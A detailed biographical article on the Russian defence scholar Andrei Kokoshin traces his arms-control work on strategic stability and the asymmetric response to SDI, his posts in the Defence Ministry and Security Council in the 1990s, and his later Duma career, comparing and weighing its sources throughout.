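# Andrei Kokoshin: career and ideas of a Russian defence scholar and Security Council secretary

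## Engineer and arms-control scholar, 1945–1991

Andrei Afanasyevich Kokoshin (born 26 October 1945) is a Russian scholar of war and arms control who became first deputy minister of defence in 1992 and, for six months in 1998, secretary of the Security Council, the Russian president's advisory body on national security. Generals, party officials and intelligence officers had nearly always held such posts in Moscow, but Kokoshin was a civilian who had spent two decades at a research institute studying US defence policy.

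Kokoshin began as an engineer. The son of an army officer, he worked as a lathe operator in Alexander Yakovlev's aircraft design bureau and finished his secondary education in 1963 at a school for young workers. In 1969 he graduated in radio-electronic devices from the Bauman institute in Moscow, which trained many of the country's weapons designers. The subject was useful in the later dispute over missile defence, much of which concerned sensors and lasers.

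Kokoshin moved from engineering to American studies and joined ISKAN, the Institute of the USA and Canada of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to Kipp's encyclopedia entry, *Kokoshin, Andrei Afanasievich*, he worked there for two decades, rose to deputy director and became known as one of the leading experts on American defence and security policy.

The reference works disagree about some of the basic facts. Math-Net.Ru's *Kokoshin, Andrey Aphanas'evich*, a page in a Russian database of scientists, has him born on 26 October 1945 and a doctor of historical sciences from 1982. Kipp gives 1946 and a doctorate in political science. Math-Net.Ru is probably right on both: it has an exact date, and the Soviet Union did not yet recognise political science as a degree field in 1982. (A Soviet doctorate was a second, higher degree, which scholars usually took in mid-career, some years after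 the equivalent of a PhD.)

Sources also differ on his academy memberships. Math-Net.Ru lists Kokoshin as a full member, or academician, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the rank above corresponding member. Kipp mentions only the Academy of Natural Sciences, a separate and younger body.

### Civilians and the military's monopoly

ISKAN was Moscow's main centre for the study of American policy. It belonged to the Academy, not the Defence Ministry. Its staff read American budgets, hearings and journals, met American visitors and wrote memoranda for the party leadership. They had much less information about Soviet forces, because the military did not share its figures.

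The Kennan Institute's *Soviet Defense Policy* (1989), a report on a 1987 conference in Washington, describes how complete that control had once been. In Leonid Brezhnev's first decade as party leader, from 1964, military spending grew by four to five per cent a year and the high command got nearly everything it asked for. Rose Gottemoeller, one of the speakers, noted that the military became the leadership's only source of advice on national security. This arrangement weakened after 1976. Spending growth fell to about two per cent, Brezhnev began to call victory in a nuclear war an illusion, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, publicly argued for more spending.

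Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in March 1985, thought the stagnant economy was the country's worst problem and arms control was the right way to deal with the West. He therefore had a use for people who understood weapons and did not owe their careers to the General Staff, and ISKAN had several. Kokoshin was one of the experts who helped prepare Soviet–American disarmament treaties in the 1980s. Kipp says he also had a part in a series of late-1980s articles that called for a radical change in defence policy: disengagement abroad, reform at home, and attention to how new technology would change what armies needed.

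### Strategic stability

Most of Kokoshin's work in these years concerns strategic stability, a condition in which neither nuclear side can gain by striking first, so neither is pushed to do so in a crisis. Equal numbers of weapons do not guarantee it. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles with ten warheads on every missile. If two warheads are enough to destroy a missile in its silo, either country can destroy the other's whole force with 20 missiles and keep 80. Both governments would know this, so in a crisis each would have a reason to fire first. If the same warheads were on submarines that the other side could not find, that reason would disappear.

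Kokoshin (2013), in *Политико-военные и военно-стратегические проблемы национальной безопасности России и международной безопасности*, a book on Russian and international security, makes the same distinction in more abstract language. Equilibrium describes the quantities on each side, while stability describes the quality of the relationship, and an equilibrium can be stable or unstable. He pictures stability as a "potential barrier", a term from physics. A ball in a hollow rolls back after a small push, but a push over the rim sends it elsewhere. Two nuclear powers deal with each other by the habits of peacetime until they cross the barrier, after which they follow a military logic that leads to nuclear war.

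Kokoshin argues that nuclear weapons are so destructive that, up to a point, differences in the size and technical quality of arsenals stop mattering. A country therefore need not spend money to match its opponent's launchers or megatonnage, so long as enough of its force would survive to retaliate. The book dates from 2013, but three retired generals write in its preface that Kokoshin produced several of his main works on stability in the 1980s, some of them secret.

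### The asymmetric response to SDI

This reasoning was tested on 23 March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced the missile-defence research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet and American analysts both saw that an imperfect missile defence would be most useful to the side that struck first. It could never stop a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles that an enemy had left after being hit. Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that American intelligence applied the same reasoning to Soviet defences in 1983.

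Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist and vice-president of the Academy, led the scientists' reply through the Committee of Soviet Scientists, a group that worked closely with American colleagues and published its findings. According to Westwick's *The strategic offense initiative?* (2008), Kokoshin co-chaired the committee's study of space weapons with Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main space science institute. They had a draft in 1983 and published the report in 1984. In 1986 Velikhov, Sagdeev and Kokoshin published a book, *Weaponry in Space*.

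Velikhov, Kokoshin and their colleagues favoured an answer that became known as the asymmetric response, which meant countering an opponent's costly weapon system with cheaper measures of a different kind instead of copying it. Soviet scientists pointed to several such measures. A booster that burns out faster gives an orbiting laser less time to aim. A missile that spins as it climbs spreads the laser's heat around its skin, so no one spot burns through. Once the engines have stopped, the missile can release decoys among its warheads, and the defence must either tell them apart or shoot at everything. Satellites that carry weapons are also vulnerable to attack because they follow predictable orbits.

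A hypothetical example shows why this could be cheap. Suppose a country has lost most of its missiles to a first strike and launches its remaining 500 warheads. The other side has 400 interceptors that never miss, so it stops 400 warheads, or 80 per cent, and 100 arrive. Now suppose the retaliating country adds four perfect decoys to each warhead, 2,000 in all, at $100,000 each. The defence faces 2,500 identical objects and can hit only 16 per cent of them. On average, it stops 80 warheads and 420 arrive.

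The decoys cost $200 million. To stop 80 per cent again, the defender needs 2,000 interceptors, 1,600 more than it has. At $5 million each, the extra interceptors cost $8 billion, 40 times as much as the decoys.

This calculation depends on the decoys being convincing. If sensors can rule out three in every four, the defence has 1,000 objects left to shoot at, 300 warheads arrive, and the cost advantage falls from 40:1 to 10:1. Decoys also don't help against a weapon that destroys the missile before it releases them, which SDI's planners hoped to do with lasers in orbit. The list of countermeasures therefore also included fast boosters, spinning missiles and attacks on satellites.

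The scientists told Soviet leaders both that SDI would be easy to beat and that it might be a first-strike weapon. Westwick quotes a warning in the 1983 draft that a space-based system could serve "as a direct weapon of attack", and the 1984 report has a chapter on strikes from orbit on ground targets. He counts the study among the evidence that Soviet fears of SDI as an offensive weapon were real.

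### What the government adopted

The main history of this episode is a 2008 book by Sergei Oznobishchev, Vladimir Potapov and V. V. Skokov, with "Velikhov, Kokoshin and others" in its subtitle. It celebrates its subjects and is not fully independent, since Potapov is one of the three generals who signed the preface to Kokoshin's 2013 book. Podvig's account is better supported because it draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the party's Central Committee. These papers show that the government at first did roughly the opposite of what the scientists wanted.

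Velikhov also chaired an official commission on beam weapons, which concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still pressed ahead, and on 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two enormous research programmes, D-20 for ground-based missile defences and SK-1000 for space-based missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. Podvig calls this the symmetric response. Many of the projects were older ones that the ministries had repackaged to secure funding. He adds that the expert reports, though sceptical, recommended further research on beam weapons, which may have helped the industry make its case.

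Soviet policy shifted after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Gorbachev and Reagan failed to agree on SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. By the summer of 1987 it had two programmes to approve. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") covered changes to the missiles themselves: shorter engine burns, heat-absorbing coatings, rotation, decoys and manoeuvring warheads. One design gave the heavy R-36M2 missile eight separate second stages, so one target became eight early in the flight. Kontseptsiya-R covered weapons against satellites. Soviet officials put its cost at about five per cent of D-20's and less than one per cent of SK-1000's.

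Those ratios support the argument about cost, though Podvig considers Soviet figures for military spending very unreliable. The government never put any of the Protivodeystviye measures into service. They were plans in case talks on cutting missiles failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Podvig argues that having these plans available gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate reductions without first settling the issue of SDI.

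It is unclear how much of this was Kokoshin's doing. The programmes of 1987 closely resemble the scientists' list, and Velikhov sat on both the public committee and the official commission, so the ideas could have passed from one to the other. But Podvig traces the measures to the ministries that built missiles and radars, dates some core projects to 1984 or earlier, and notes that most of the ideas were widely known at the time. His article mentions Kokoshin only as an editor of the 1986 book. Many accounts credit the change in Soviet policy on SDI to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who attacked that policy at a Moscow forum in February 1987, weeks after his release from internal exile. Westwick doubts that one physicist could have changed the policy, and he notes that Soviet negotiators went on tying cuts in long-range missiles to SDI until 1989. Kokoshin seems to have helped make the case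 for cheap countermeasures early and in public, and the ministries seem to have accepted it later, partly because it served their own interests.

### Conventional forces: the Kokoshin–Larionov models

A war in Europe between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would probably have started with tanks and aircraft and become nuclear when one side began to lose. Stability therefore depended on conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. In 1987 the Warsaw Pact declared in Berlin that its doctrine was now defensive, and Gorbachev spoke of "reasonable sufficiency" in arms, but neither statement specified how armies should be deployed.

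Kokoshin tried to fill the gap with Valentin Larionov, a general and military theorist. In 1987 they published an article on the battle of Kursk, where in 1943 the Red Army had dug in, let the Germans attack and then driven them back. A year later, in the journal *World Economy and International Relations*, they set out four ways in which two opposing alliances might prepare for war:

1. **Immediate counter-offensive.** Each side plans to answer an attack at once with an offensive of its own, so both keep large armoured forces near the border.
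2. **Defence, then a decisive counter-offensive.** Each side first holds prepared lines, then advances into the enemy's territory to destroy his army. Kursk is the example.
3. **Defence, then restoration of the border.** Each side can throw an invader out but does not pursue him across the frontier. The Soviet campaign against Japan at Khalkhin Gol in 1939 followed this pattern.
4. **Purely defensive forces.** Neither side has the means for a large offensive of any kind. Counter-attacks are local and serve only to recover lost positions.

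The order matters because an army that can counter-attack deep into enemy territory can also invade it. A government facing such an army cannot tell whether it plans to retaliate or to invade, and in a crisis has to assume invasion. Immediate counter-offensive is the most dangerous arrangement because whoever moves first gains most. Purely defensive forces remove that advantage, provided both sides adopt them and each can check that the other has.

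Many officers were unwilling to go that far down the list. Dmitry Yazov, who became defence minister in 1987, wrote that year that defence alone cannot rout an aggressor, so the army must be able to go over to a decisive offensive after repelling an attack. This objection is serious, because an attacker who risks only being pushed back to his own border can try again at a time and place of his choosing. The reply is that a nuclear power can already punish an aggressor without tank armies.

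The General Staff did change its plans. Hines and Mahoney (1991), in *Defense and Counteroffensive Under the New Soviet Military Doctrine*, studied its thinking from 1987 to 1989 about a war in Europe. They found new concepts for large-scale defence and a counter-offensive phase to follow it. That puts the plans somewhere in the middle of Kokoshin and Larionov's scale, well short of purely defensive forces.

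Civilians and soldiers were not simply on opposite sides of the argument. Larionov was a general, and General of the Army Vladimir Lobov wrote an article with Kokoshin in 1990 reviving the ideas of Alexander Svechin, a strategist of the 1920s who had argued for the value of defence. Stoecker (1991), in *Historical Roots of Contemporary Debates on Soviet Military Doctrine and Defense*, doubted that such old texts had much direct relevance to the armies of 1990. She thought their use was political, because they gave the new doctrine a Soviet precedent.

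### The modelling laboratory and the coup

As deputy director of ISKAN, Kokoshin also supervised a laboratory for artificial intelligence and mathematical modelling, which Velikhov had decided to create. Its staff built computer models of strategic stability. Kokoshin's own research at the time indicates that such models had to account for the effects of nuclear explosions, the performance of offensive and defensive weapons, and how leaders and commanders make decisions. An analyst can then vary one factor, such as the number of interceptors, and see whether enough of the retaliatory force still gets through to make a first strike pointless.

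According to an article by V. Zolotarev and V. Potapov in the weekly *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye*, the models were given to the General Staff for its own use. The article appeared in October 2020, days before Kokoshin's 75th birthday. Both men had sat on the editorial board of his 2013 book, and Potapov, a general, co-wrote the history of the asymmetric response. The transfer is plausible, given Velikhov's standing with the military. But the General Staff could have accepted the models without using them in war planning, and the claim does not cover what the officers did with them.

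In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including Yazov, detained Gorbachev and tried to take power. Kipp records that Kokoshin opposed the coup. It collapsed within three days, Yazov went to prison, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin made Kokoshin first deputy minister of defence.

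## Defence Ministry and Security Council, 1992–1998

Yeltsin signed the decree appointing Kokoshin on 3 April 1992. The Defence Ministry was new and had no full-time minister. Russia was still separating its forces from those of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the association that most of the former Soviet republics had joined.

Accounts differ about Kokoshin's first title. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kokoshin Named New Security Council Secretary* describes him and General Pavel Grachev as "co-defense ministers" in the spring of 1992, but lists of office-holders show both men as first deputy ministers. The lists are correct, because Yeltsin himself was the minister. He had held the post on an interim basis since early April, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Young Russian General Pushes Long-Awaited Changes*. The two first deputies presumably ran the ministry between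 them, which "co-ministers" loosely describes.

In May 1992 Yeltsin appointed Grachev, a 44-year-old paratrooper with a medal from Afghanistan, as defence minister. Yeltsin was indebted to Grachev, who had commanded the airborne troops during the August 1991 coup and refused Yazov's order to send them against Yeltsin, though there were rumours that he had backed the plotters at first. Kokoshin had also opposed the coup, but he did not command any troops.

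Some reformers wanted a civilian defence minister. Grachev told reporters that commanders and soldiers would not accept one during the transition, and many analysts thought Yeltsin was trying to avoid a confrontation with the officers. In his Moscow Times article *Grachev's Portfolio*, the Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer called this argument a cover. He wrote that Yeltsin wanted personal control of the army and that a professional soldier would obey him without question.

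### Buying weapons without money

In April 1992 General Dmitri Volkogonov, an adviser to Yeltsin, listed Kokoshin's duties as arms purchases, the budget, military-political questions and the welfare of servicemen, according to a directory of Russian officials kept by the Federation of American Scientists. In practice Kokoshin mainly handled military-technical policy, the Russian term for decisions on weapons research, procurement and the defence industry. In January 1996 he also became state secretary, which gave him more freedom to deal with parliament.

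Kokoshin took over procurement as the money for it ran out. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that by the mid-1990s Russia was trying to hold military spending to about 4 per cent of GDP, against 7.9 per cent in Soviet times. The economy had also shrunk. Procurement tends to suffer most from such cuts because a government can put off buying missiles but has to feed and pay its soldiers every month.

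A ministry in this position can spread its orders thinly, which keeps every factory open but makes each weapon expensive, or it can concentrate on a few designs and let some factories and design teams go. Blank, an analyst at the US Army War College, complained in *Russia's Armed Forces on the Brink of Reform* (1998) that Russia was still producing five different fighter planes. This suggests the ministry had not narrowed its orders to a few designs, at least for aircraft.

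Even a favoured programme such as the Topol-M, a new land-based nuclear missile, received little money. The Soviet Union had built about 48 of the older Topol a year in the 1980s. PONARS Eurasia's *Nuclear Weapons and Russia's Economic Crisis*, written after the 1998 crash, puts the most economical production rate for the new missile at 30 to 40 a year. Russia installed two in December 1997 and began adding five more in October 1998. At the price quoted at the time, $35 million each, 30 to 40 missiles would have cost between $1.05 billion and $1.4 billion a year. The defence budget for 1997 was about $18.9 billion.

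In 1996 the government approved Russia's first State Armaments Programme, a multi-year plan for developing and buying weapons. It was meant to let designers and factories plan beyond the next annual budget. Kokoshin led the work, according to his entry in the state-supported Great Russian Encyclopedia. This is believable, since procurement was his job, but the plan did not guarantee funding. For 1997 the Defence Ministry first asked for 230 trillion roubles and the budget allowed 104 trillion, according to *Foreign and Security Policy Decisionmaking Under Yeltsin* (Larrabee and Karasik, 1997), a study for the RAND research institute.

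Kokoshin's biographers also name him as one of the drafters of three laws. A law of December 1995 governed the state defence order, the government's annual contracts with arms manufacturers. The Law on Defence of 31 May 1996 set out who was responsible for what in running the armed forces. The mobilisation law of 1997 (No. 31-FZ) defined the wartime duties of officials, citizens and organisations. It covered organisations under any form of ownership, which mattered because many of the factories the state would need in a war were now in private hands. Kokoshin's share in the drafting is hard to isolate because many people work on such laws, but as state secretary he would at least have had reason to be involved in those of 1996 and 1997.

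Summaries of Kokoshin's career say that he supervised the creation of the Topol-M, the Iskander short-range missile, the Borei-class missile submarine and the Su-34 bomber, among others. They give no source for the list and do not describe any decision he took. He was in charge of arms purchases for five years, so the projects that survived did so partly under him. But other people also supported weapons projects. Blank mentions that Moscow's mayor, Yuri Luzhkov, was supporting the construction of a nuclear submarine at Severodvinsk, where the Borei boats were built. Most of the results came much later, with the Iskander entering service in 2006 and the first Borei in 2013.

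### Figurehead or reformer

The Jamestown Foundation reported in 1998 that many in the defence establishment regarded Kokoshin as a civilian figurehead whose purpose was to impress the West. However, *Time for a Civilian at Defense*, in The Moscow Times, called for Yeltsin to replace Grachev with Kokoshin and described him as widely respected inside the military.

Both could be true, since officers can respect a man and still exclude him from their decisions. Felgenhauer wrote that Kokoshin had failed in two and a half years to lay the foundations of a civilian ministry, and he blamed Yeltsin for not backing him. Blank quotes Felgenhauer's later description of the ministry as "a pyramid of purely military staffs" that the political leadership could not control. The charge that Kokoshin was a figurehead therefore looks fair on civilian control, where he changed little, but less fair on procurement,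 where he had real responsibilities and very little money to spend.

When Kokoshin left, Yeltsin gave his post to another civilian, Nikolai Mikhailov, a fellow Bauman graduate who had made his career in defence electronics, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin Appoints Another Civilian to Russia's Defense Ministry*.

### The reform dispute of 1996–97

Grachev lost his job on 18 June 1996, the day Yeltsin appointed Alexander Lebed, a popular retired general, secretary of the Security Council. The new defence minister, General Igor Rodionov, was Lebed's candidate. Yeltsin soon stopped trusting Lebed. In July he created a separate Defence Council, with much the same members, and gave it most of the Security Council's work on the armed forces. Its secretary was Yury Baturin, a civilian who had been Yeltsin's national security adviser.

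The Defence Council outlasted its original purpose after Yeltsin dismissed Lebed in October. Larrabee and Karasik found that it had become the main body for coordinating military reform, with a staff of about 53 and roughly monthly meetings. Yeltsin chaired it, and the Interior Ministry and border guards had seats alongside the Defence Ministry, so it could discuss all of Russia's armed services together.

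The Jamestown Foundation oversimplifies what followed by describing it as a fight between Baturin's reformers and hard-liners led by Rodionov. Rodionov wanted a smaller and more mobile army, and had tried to cut the airborne troops from 63,000 to 48,000 over their commanders' objections. In October 1996 the Defence Council approved the outline of a reform that would reduce the armed forces to 1.2 million. A later draft, leaked to the press, would have cut the other power ministries by 30 per cent by 2000 and expanded the army again to 1.7 million once the economy had recovered.

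The real quarrel was over money. Baturin's side wanted a smaller army because the country could not afford the existing one, while Rodionov said that reductions also cost money, since discharged officers were entitled to housing and severance pay. Figures in Kipp's essay on the Federation of American Scientists website support Rodionov. The 1997 budget set aside 3.7 trillion roubles for reductions, enough to discharge 50,000 men at 74 million roubles (about $13,000) each. At that rate, a cut from 1.5 million to 1.2 million men would have cost some 22 trillion roubles, more than a fifth of that year's defence budget. Alexei Arbatov, a defence specialist in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, shared Baturin's aim but agreed with Rodionov about the cost.

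In February 1997 Rodionov went too far, saying publicly that, for lack of funds, he could not guarantee the reliability of Russia's nuclear forces and that the country might eventually lose control of its missiles. Baturin denied this. In May Yeltsin dismissed Rodionov and appointed General Igor Sergeev, the commander of the land-based nuclear missiles, who was more willing to carry out reform with the money available.

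Baturin lost his own post three months later. Yeltsin made Kokoshin secretary of the Defence Council and state military inspector by a decree of 28 August 1997. (Kipp's encyclopedia entry dates this to May, possibly through confusion with Rodionov's dismissal.) According to the Jamestown Foundation, Yeltsin chose Kokoshin because he was a reformer whom the generals found easier to accept. Baturin's relations with the ministry had been bad for years. Felgenhauer reported in *Who Is Really Behind Decisions on Defense* that Baturin and Grachev barely spoke and that Baturin telephoned a deputy minister when he needed something. Kokoshin knew the generals from five years of working beside them. He also had few enemies in the Kremlin, and two *Kommersant* reporters wrote that he belonged to no Kremlin or government faction.

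The new post of inspector came with an agency that audited the army and led the fight against corruption in it. In principle, this gave a civilian his first real means of finding out where the military's money went. But Blank saw the inspectorate as another of the bodies that Yeltsin set up to keep the defence establishment divided and under his control, and he thought the ministry and the General Staff were waiting out the reform decrees.

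### Secretary of the Security Council

On 3 March 1998 Yeltsin abolished the Defence Council, moved the State Military Inspectorate into the Security Council and made Kokoshin the Security Council's secretary. His predecessor, Ivan Rybkin, became a deputy prime minister. On television that evening, Kokoshin called the merger "a unification of three apparatuses, a kind of synthesis", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *3 Russian Security Agencies Are Consolidated by Yeltsin*.

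The Security Council dated from 1992. The president chairs it, and its members include the prime minister and the heads of the main ministries. The secretary runs the staff, prepares decisions and follows up on them, but commands no troops or ministry, so his influence depends heavily on the president. The council was strongest under Lebed, but after Yeltsin created the Defence Council, it was left to deal mostly with Chechnya. Its recovery began in December 1997, when Yeltsin approved a National Security Concept that appeared to give its secretary a coordinating role over the power ministries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin Decree Strengthens Russian Security Council*.

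Kokoshin wanted a narrower Security Council. He said it would drop economics and foreign policy, which other agencies already handled, as Ingram reported in *Russia Creates Security Council* (1998).

Observers disagreed about whether the merger meant much. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1998), an analysis published the next day, described it as either a long-awaited attempt at efficiency or a manoeuvre to give an impression of movement. Yeltsin gave Kokoshin and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin a month to produce new proposals for military reform, but dismissed Chernomyrdin before the month was up.

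Kokoshin brought in some of his own people. One was General Vladimir Potapov, who came from the inspectorate and became a deputy secretary responsible for military development. The Russian press described him as a key member of Kokoshin's entourage. Potapov later co-wrote the history of the asymmetric response and the 2020 birthday article, so he was writing about Kokoshin's career as a former subordinate.

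### The policy concept to 2005

The main product of Kokoshin's six months was a document on state policy for military development up to 2005, which Yeltsin approved in late July 1998. Earlier plans had mostly dealt with the Defence Ministry's forces, but this one covered all the power ministries, which was harder. The Interior Ministry alone had about 257,000 troops, organised in divisions and brigades like an army, and the border service had some 220,000. Several of these forces had been growing while the army shrank.

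The Jamestown Foundation's *Military Reform* (1998) summarises the contents. Russia's nuclear deterrent made large-scale war unlikely, and the likelier dangers were small wars and internal conflicts. The Defence Ministry and the General Staff would handle threats from abroad, and the Interior Ministry would take the lead at home. The Interior Ministry's troops would become a Federal Guard made up entirely of contract volunteers. The border service would move gradually to mainly non-military work.

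The logic is that Russia could not pay for several armies. If one ministry is clearly responsible for each kind of threat, the others no longer need their own tanks and staffs to deal with it. Not all of this was new. In December 1997, three months before Kokoshin took over the Security Council, Yeltsin had already approved a plan to turn the border troops into a non-military service, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin Approves Changes for Russia's Border Troops* (1997) reported.

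The Jamestown analysts doubted that the concept would survive opposition from the bureaucracies it threatened, and in the short run they were right. No Federal Guard was created, and the Interior Ministry kept its troops, many of them conscripts, until 2016, when President Vladimir Putin turned them into a National Guard under his own authority. Putin abolished the separate border service in 2003 and gave its work to the FSB, the main domestic security agency. Both changes resemble parts of the 1998 plan, but they were meant to concentrate armed force under trusted agencies, whereas Kokoshin's plan was meant to save money and settle which agency did what.

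### Decisions on nuclear forces

On 3 July 1998 the Security Council met to settle long-term nuclear policy. Kokoshin's biographers say that he supervised the preparation of the decisions. Russia would keep all three parts of its strategic forces (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers), its shorter-range nuclear weapons, and the laboratories and factories that designed and built the warheads. Kokoshin discussed the meeting on VID's television programme *Peak Hour* (1998), along with Russia's reaction to the nuclear tests India and Pakistan had carried out that May.

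This was expensive for a government with so little money, and there was a case for relying on land-based missiles alone, which cost less to run than submarines. But keeping three kinds of force fits the reasoning about stability that Kokoshin had brought from ISKAN, since a first strike is much less likely to destroy all three than to destroy one.

The three-part structure lasted, but the balance within it was soon disputed. In November 1998 Yeltsin approved Sergeev's proposal to put all the strategic forces under a single command. Some senior officers were ready to resign over it, according to a press report that Michael Reardon and Fred Drummond cite in *The ISCIP Analyst, Volume III, Issue 17* (1998), a Boston University bulletin. The plan was never carried out. In the summer of 2000 the land-based missile force lost its traditional first place after a fierce struggle among the generals.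 Sokov, a specialist on Russian nuclear policy, adds that the government partly reversed this change two years later.

After the August 1998 financial crash, the new first deputy prime minister, Yuri Maslyukov, announced that Russia would build 30 to 40 Topol-M missiles a year. A test of the missile failed on 26 October, and the government did not appear to be paying the factory at the time. Russia deployed at most about ten of the missiles a year over the next few years.

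### The dismissal of 10 September 1998

In August 1998 the government devalued the rouble and stopped payment on much of its debt. Sergei Rogov, who now directed Kokoshin's old institute, estimated that the army would have to shrink to 12 or 15 divisions within two or three years, enough for a small border conflict and little more. Yeltsin dismissed his prime minister, Sergei Kirienko, and tried to bring back Chernomyrdin, but the Duma refused to confirm him. On 10 September Yeltsin nominated the foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, instead, and removed Kokoshin the same day.

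The timing is the best, and almost the only, evidence that Kokoshin's dismissal was connected to Primakov's nomination. The Jamestown Foundation's *Primakov In; Kokoshin Out?*, which appeared the next day, describes the dismissal as "presumably tied" to the nomination. It also notes that after a trip to Israel in August, Kokoshin had told a television interviewer that Moscow's Middle East policy should give more weight to good relations with Israel, an implied criticism of Primakov, whose policy it was. Kokoshin certainly made the remarks, but nothing shows that he was dismissed because of them.

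In a second story, Kokoshin and Primakov competed for control of the power ministries. During the weeks without a confirmed prime minister, nobody was holding the ministries' regular meetings. Kokoshin wanted to hold them in his Kremlin office and Primakov at the Foreign Ministry, and the ministers went to Primakov. Susan Cavan, writing in the same Boston University bulletin, took this from a profile of Primakov in the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets*, published seven weeks after the dismissal, and gives no other source. It is a newspaper anecdote, but a plausible one, and if true it would mean that Kokoshin had lost much of his authority before he lost his post.

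The third explanation is that Kokoshin's economic initiatives led to his dismissal. On the afternoon of 10 September the news agency Interfax reported that the Security Council had drawn up measures to stabilise the economy. About six hours later it reported that Russian financiers did not rule out a link between his economic initiatives and his dismissal. Kipp cites both reports. The measures seem to have been real, and they took Kokoshin into economic matters, which he had promised in March to leave alone. But the financiers were only speculating about a link to his dismissal.

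None of these reports quotes Yeltsin's own reasons for replacing Kokoshin. It seems most likely, though this is an inference, that Primakov, the new prime minister, had strong views on foreign and security policy and little use for a Security Council secretary who was building up his own authority in the same area, and that Yeltsin needed Primakov more than Kokoshin. Yeltsin replaced Kokoshin with General Nikolai Bordyuzha, the head of the border service, one of the forces that the concept approved in July was supposed to make mainly non-military.

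## Parliament, universities and the Academy of Sciences, 1998–2026

Within months of his dismissal, Kokoshin joined Fatherland, a movement opposed to Yeltsin's record. Yuri Luzhkov, the mayor of Moscow, set it up in November 1998, intending to run for president. The online encyclopedia article *Fatherland (Russia)* lists Kokoshin among its founders. RFE/RL reported that the movement held its first congress on 19 December and registered the same day, the last to do so before the deadline for the 1999 parliamentary election.

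Luzhkov used the founding congress of his Otechestvo movement to attack the economic policies and privatisations of 1992–98. An official from Yeltsin's staff replied that 70 per cent of the audience had held government posts in those years. The Jamestown Foundation's *Luzhkov's “Otechestvo” Holds Founding Congress in Moscow* (1998) reports the exchange and names Kokoshin among the former officials in the movement, along with a former interior minister and Yeltsin's former spokesman. Kokoshin had held government posts in that period, but he had worked on weapons and army reform, not privatisation.

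In 1999 Fatherland joined a group of regional governors to form the bloc Fatherland – All Russia. Yevgeny Primakov headed its list. His nomination as prime minister had coincided with Kokoshin's dismissal, and Yeltsin had since dismissed Primakov too. Kokoshin and Primakov may have fought over the power ministries in 1998, but they ran together a year later. The bloc came third, and Kokoshin won a seat.

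### Three terms in the Duma

Kokoshin sat in the Duma from January 2000 to December 2011. In each term he held a senior post on a different committee, where bills are examined before the full house votes. He began as deputy chairman of the committee on industry, construction and high technology, a post that suited his five years of experience buying weapons. Kipp says he also chaired expert councils on biotechnology and information technology. His biographers do not credit him with any law from his time in the Duma.

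Kokoshin moved from the opposition to the governing party at the end of 2001, when his party, Fatherland – All Russia, merged with Unity, the Kremlin's party, to form United Russia. He won re-election with United Russia in 2003 and 2007. After the 2003 election the party had around two-thirds of the seats, so the government no longer had to bargain for votes. This probably left a committee chairman with more to do as a spokesman than as a lawmaker.

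Kokoshin's work as chairman of the committee on the CIS and "compatriots" was the more visible part of his second term. "Compatriots" is the official word for people abroad, mostly Russian speakers, whom Moscow regards as having ties to Russia. The committee's main concern was Ukraine, where mass protests in the winter of 2004–05 overturned a rigged presidential election and the pro-Western candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, won the rerun.

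Two days before Yushchenko took office, Kokoshin said that Russia fully acknowledged Ukraine's sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity, according to Interfax's *Russia interested in strong Ukraine*. He also expected Ukraine to join a planned economic union with Russia, stay out of military blocs and deal with the status of the Russian language in its east and south. He did not rule out closer ties with Europe, which he thought the two countries should pursue together. This was close to official policy. Russia had recognised Ukraine's borders in a 1997 treaty and continued to do so until it annexed Crimea in 2014, by which time Kokoshin had left parliament.

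By the spring of 2007 Kokoshin's tone was much harsher. Yushchenko had dissolved the Ukrainian parliament, and while the Constitutional Court was considering whether he had the right to, he dismissed two of its judges. Kokoshin's committee drafted a statement of protest, which it planned to send to parliaments across Europe and in China and India. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported his argument that the dismissals broke Ukrainian law in both form and procedure and were preventing the court from functioning. He was also concerned that the crisis might disrupt the flow of Russian oil and gas through Ukraine to Europe.

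The legal complaint had some substance, since President Yushchenko was removing judges who were about to rule on his own decree. But Moscow was not neutral, because a ruling against him would have helped his rival Viktor Yanukovych, whom it had backed in 2004. The statement had no legal force in Ukraine.

Kokoshin's views on Georgia are better documented because Ortiz interviewed him about them for an American journal, in *Through a Russian lens*. They spoke in Washington in the autumn of 2006, when Georgia was threatening to retake South Ossetia, a region that had broken away in a war in the early 1990s. Kokoshin blamed a "Party of War" in the Georgian government, which he said counted on help from American troops. He thought the United States had encouraged this hope by training and equipping Georgia's army, whatever Washington intended. He warned that small countries sometimes drag large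 ones into conflicts that neither large country wants. He said Russia would respond "very decisively and very strongly" if Georgian forces moved in.

In August 2008 Georgia attacked the South Ossetian capital, and Russia defeated the Georgian army in five days. An inquiry for the European Union later found that the Georgian assault had started the open fighting, after a long period of provocations and incidents. Kokoshin was right about the sequence, but he presented Russia as a bystander that might be drawn in, although Russia had been supporting the separatists for years.

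He was also less respectful of Georgia's borders than of Ukraine's. He told Ortiz that the breakaway regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia became part of Georgia only in Stalin's time. This is doubtful for South Ossetia, which the Soviet authorities made an autonomous region of Georgia in April 1922, when Lenin was still in charge.

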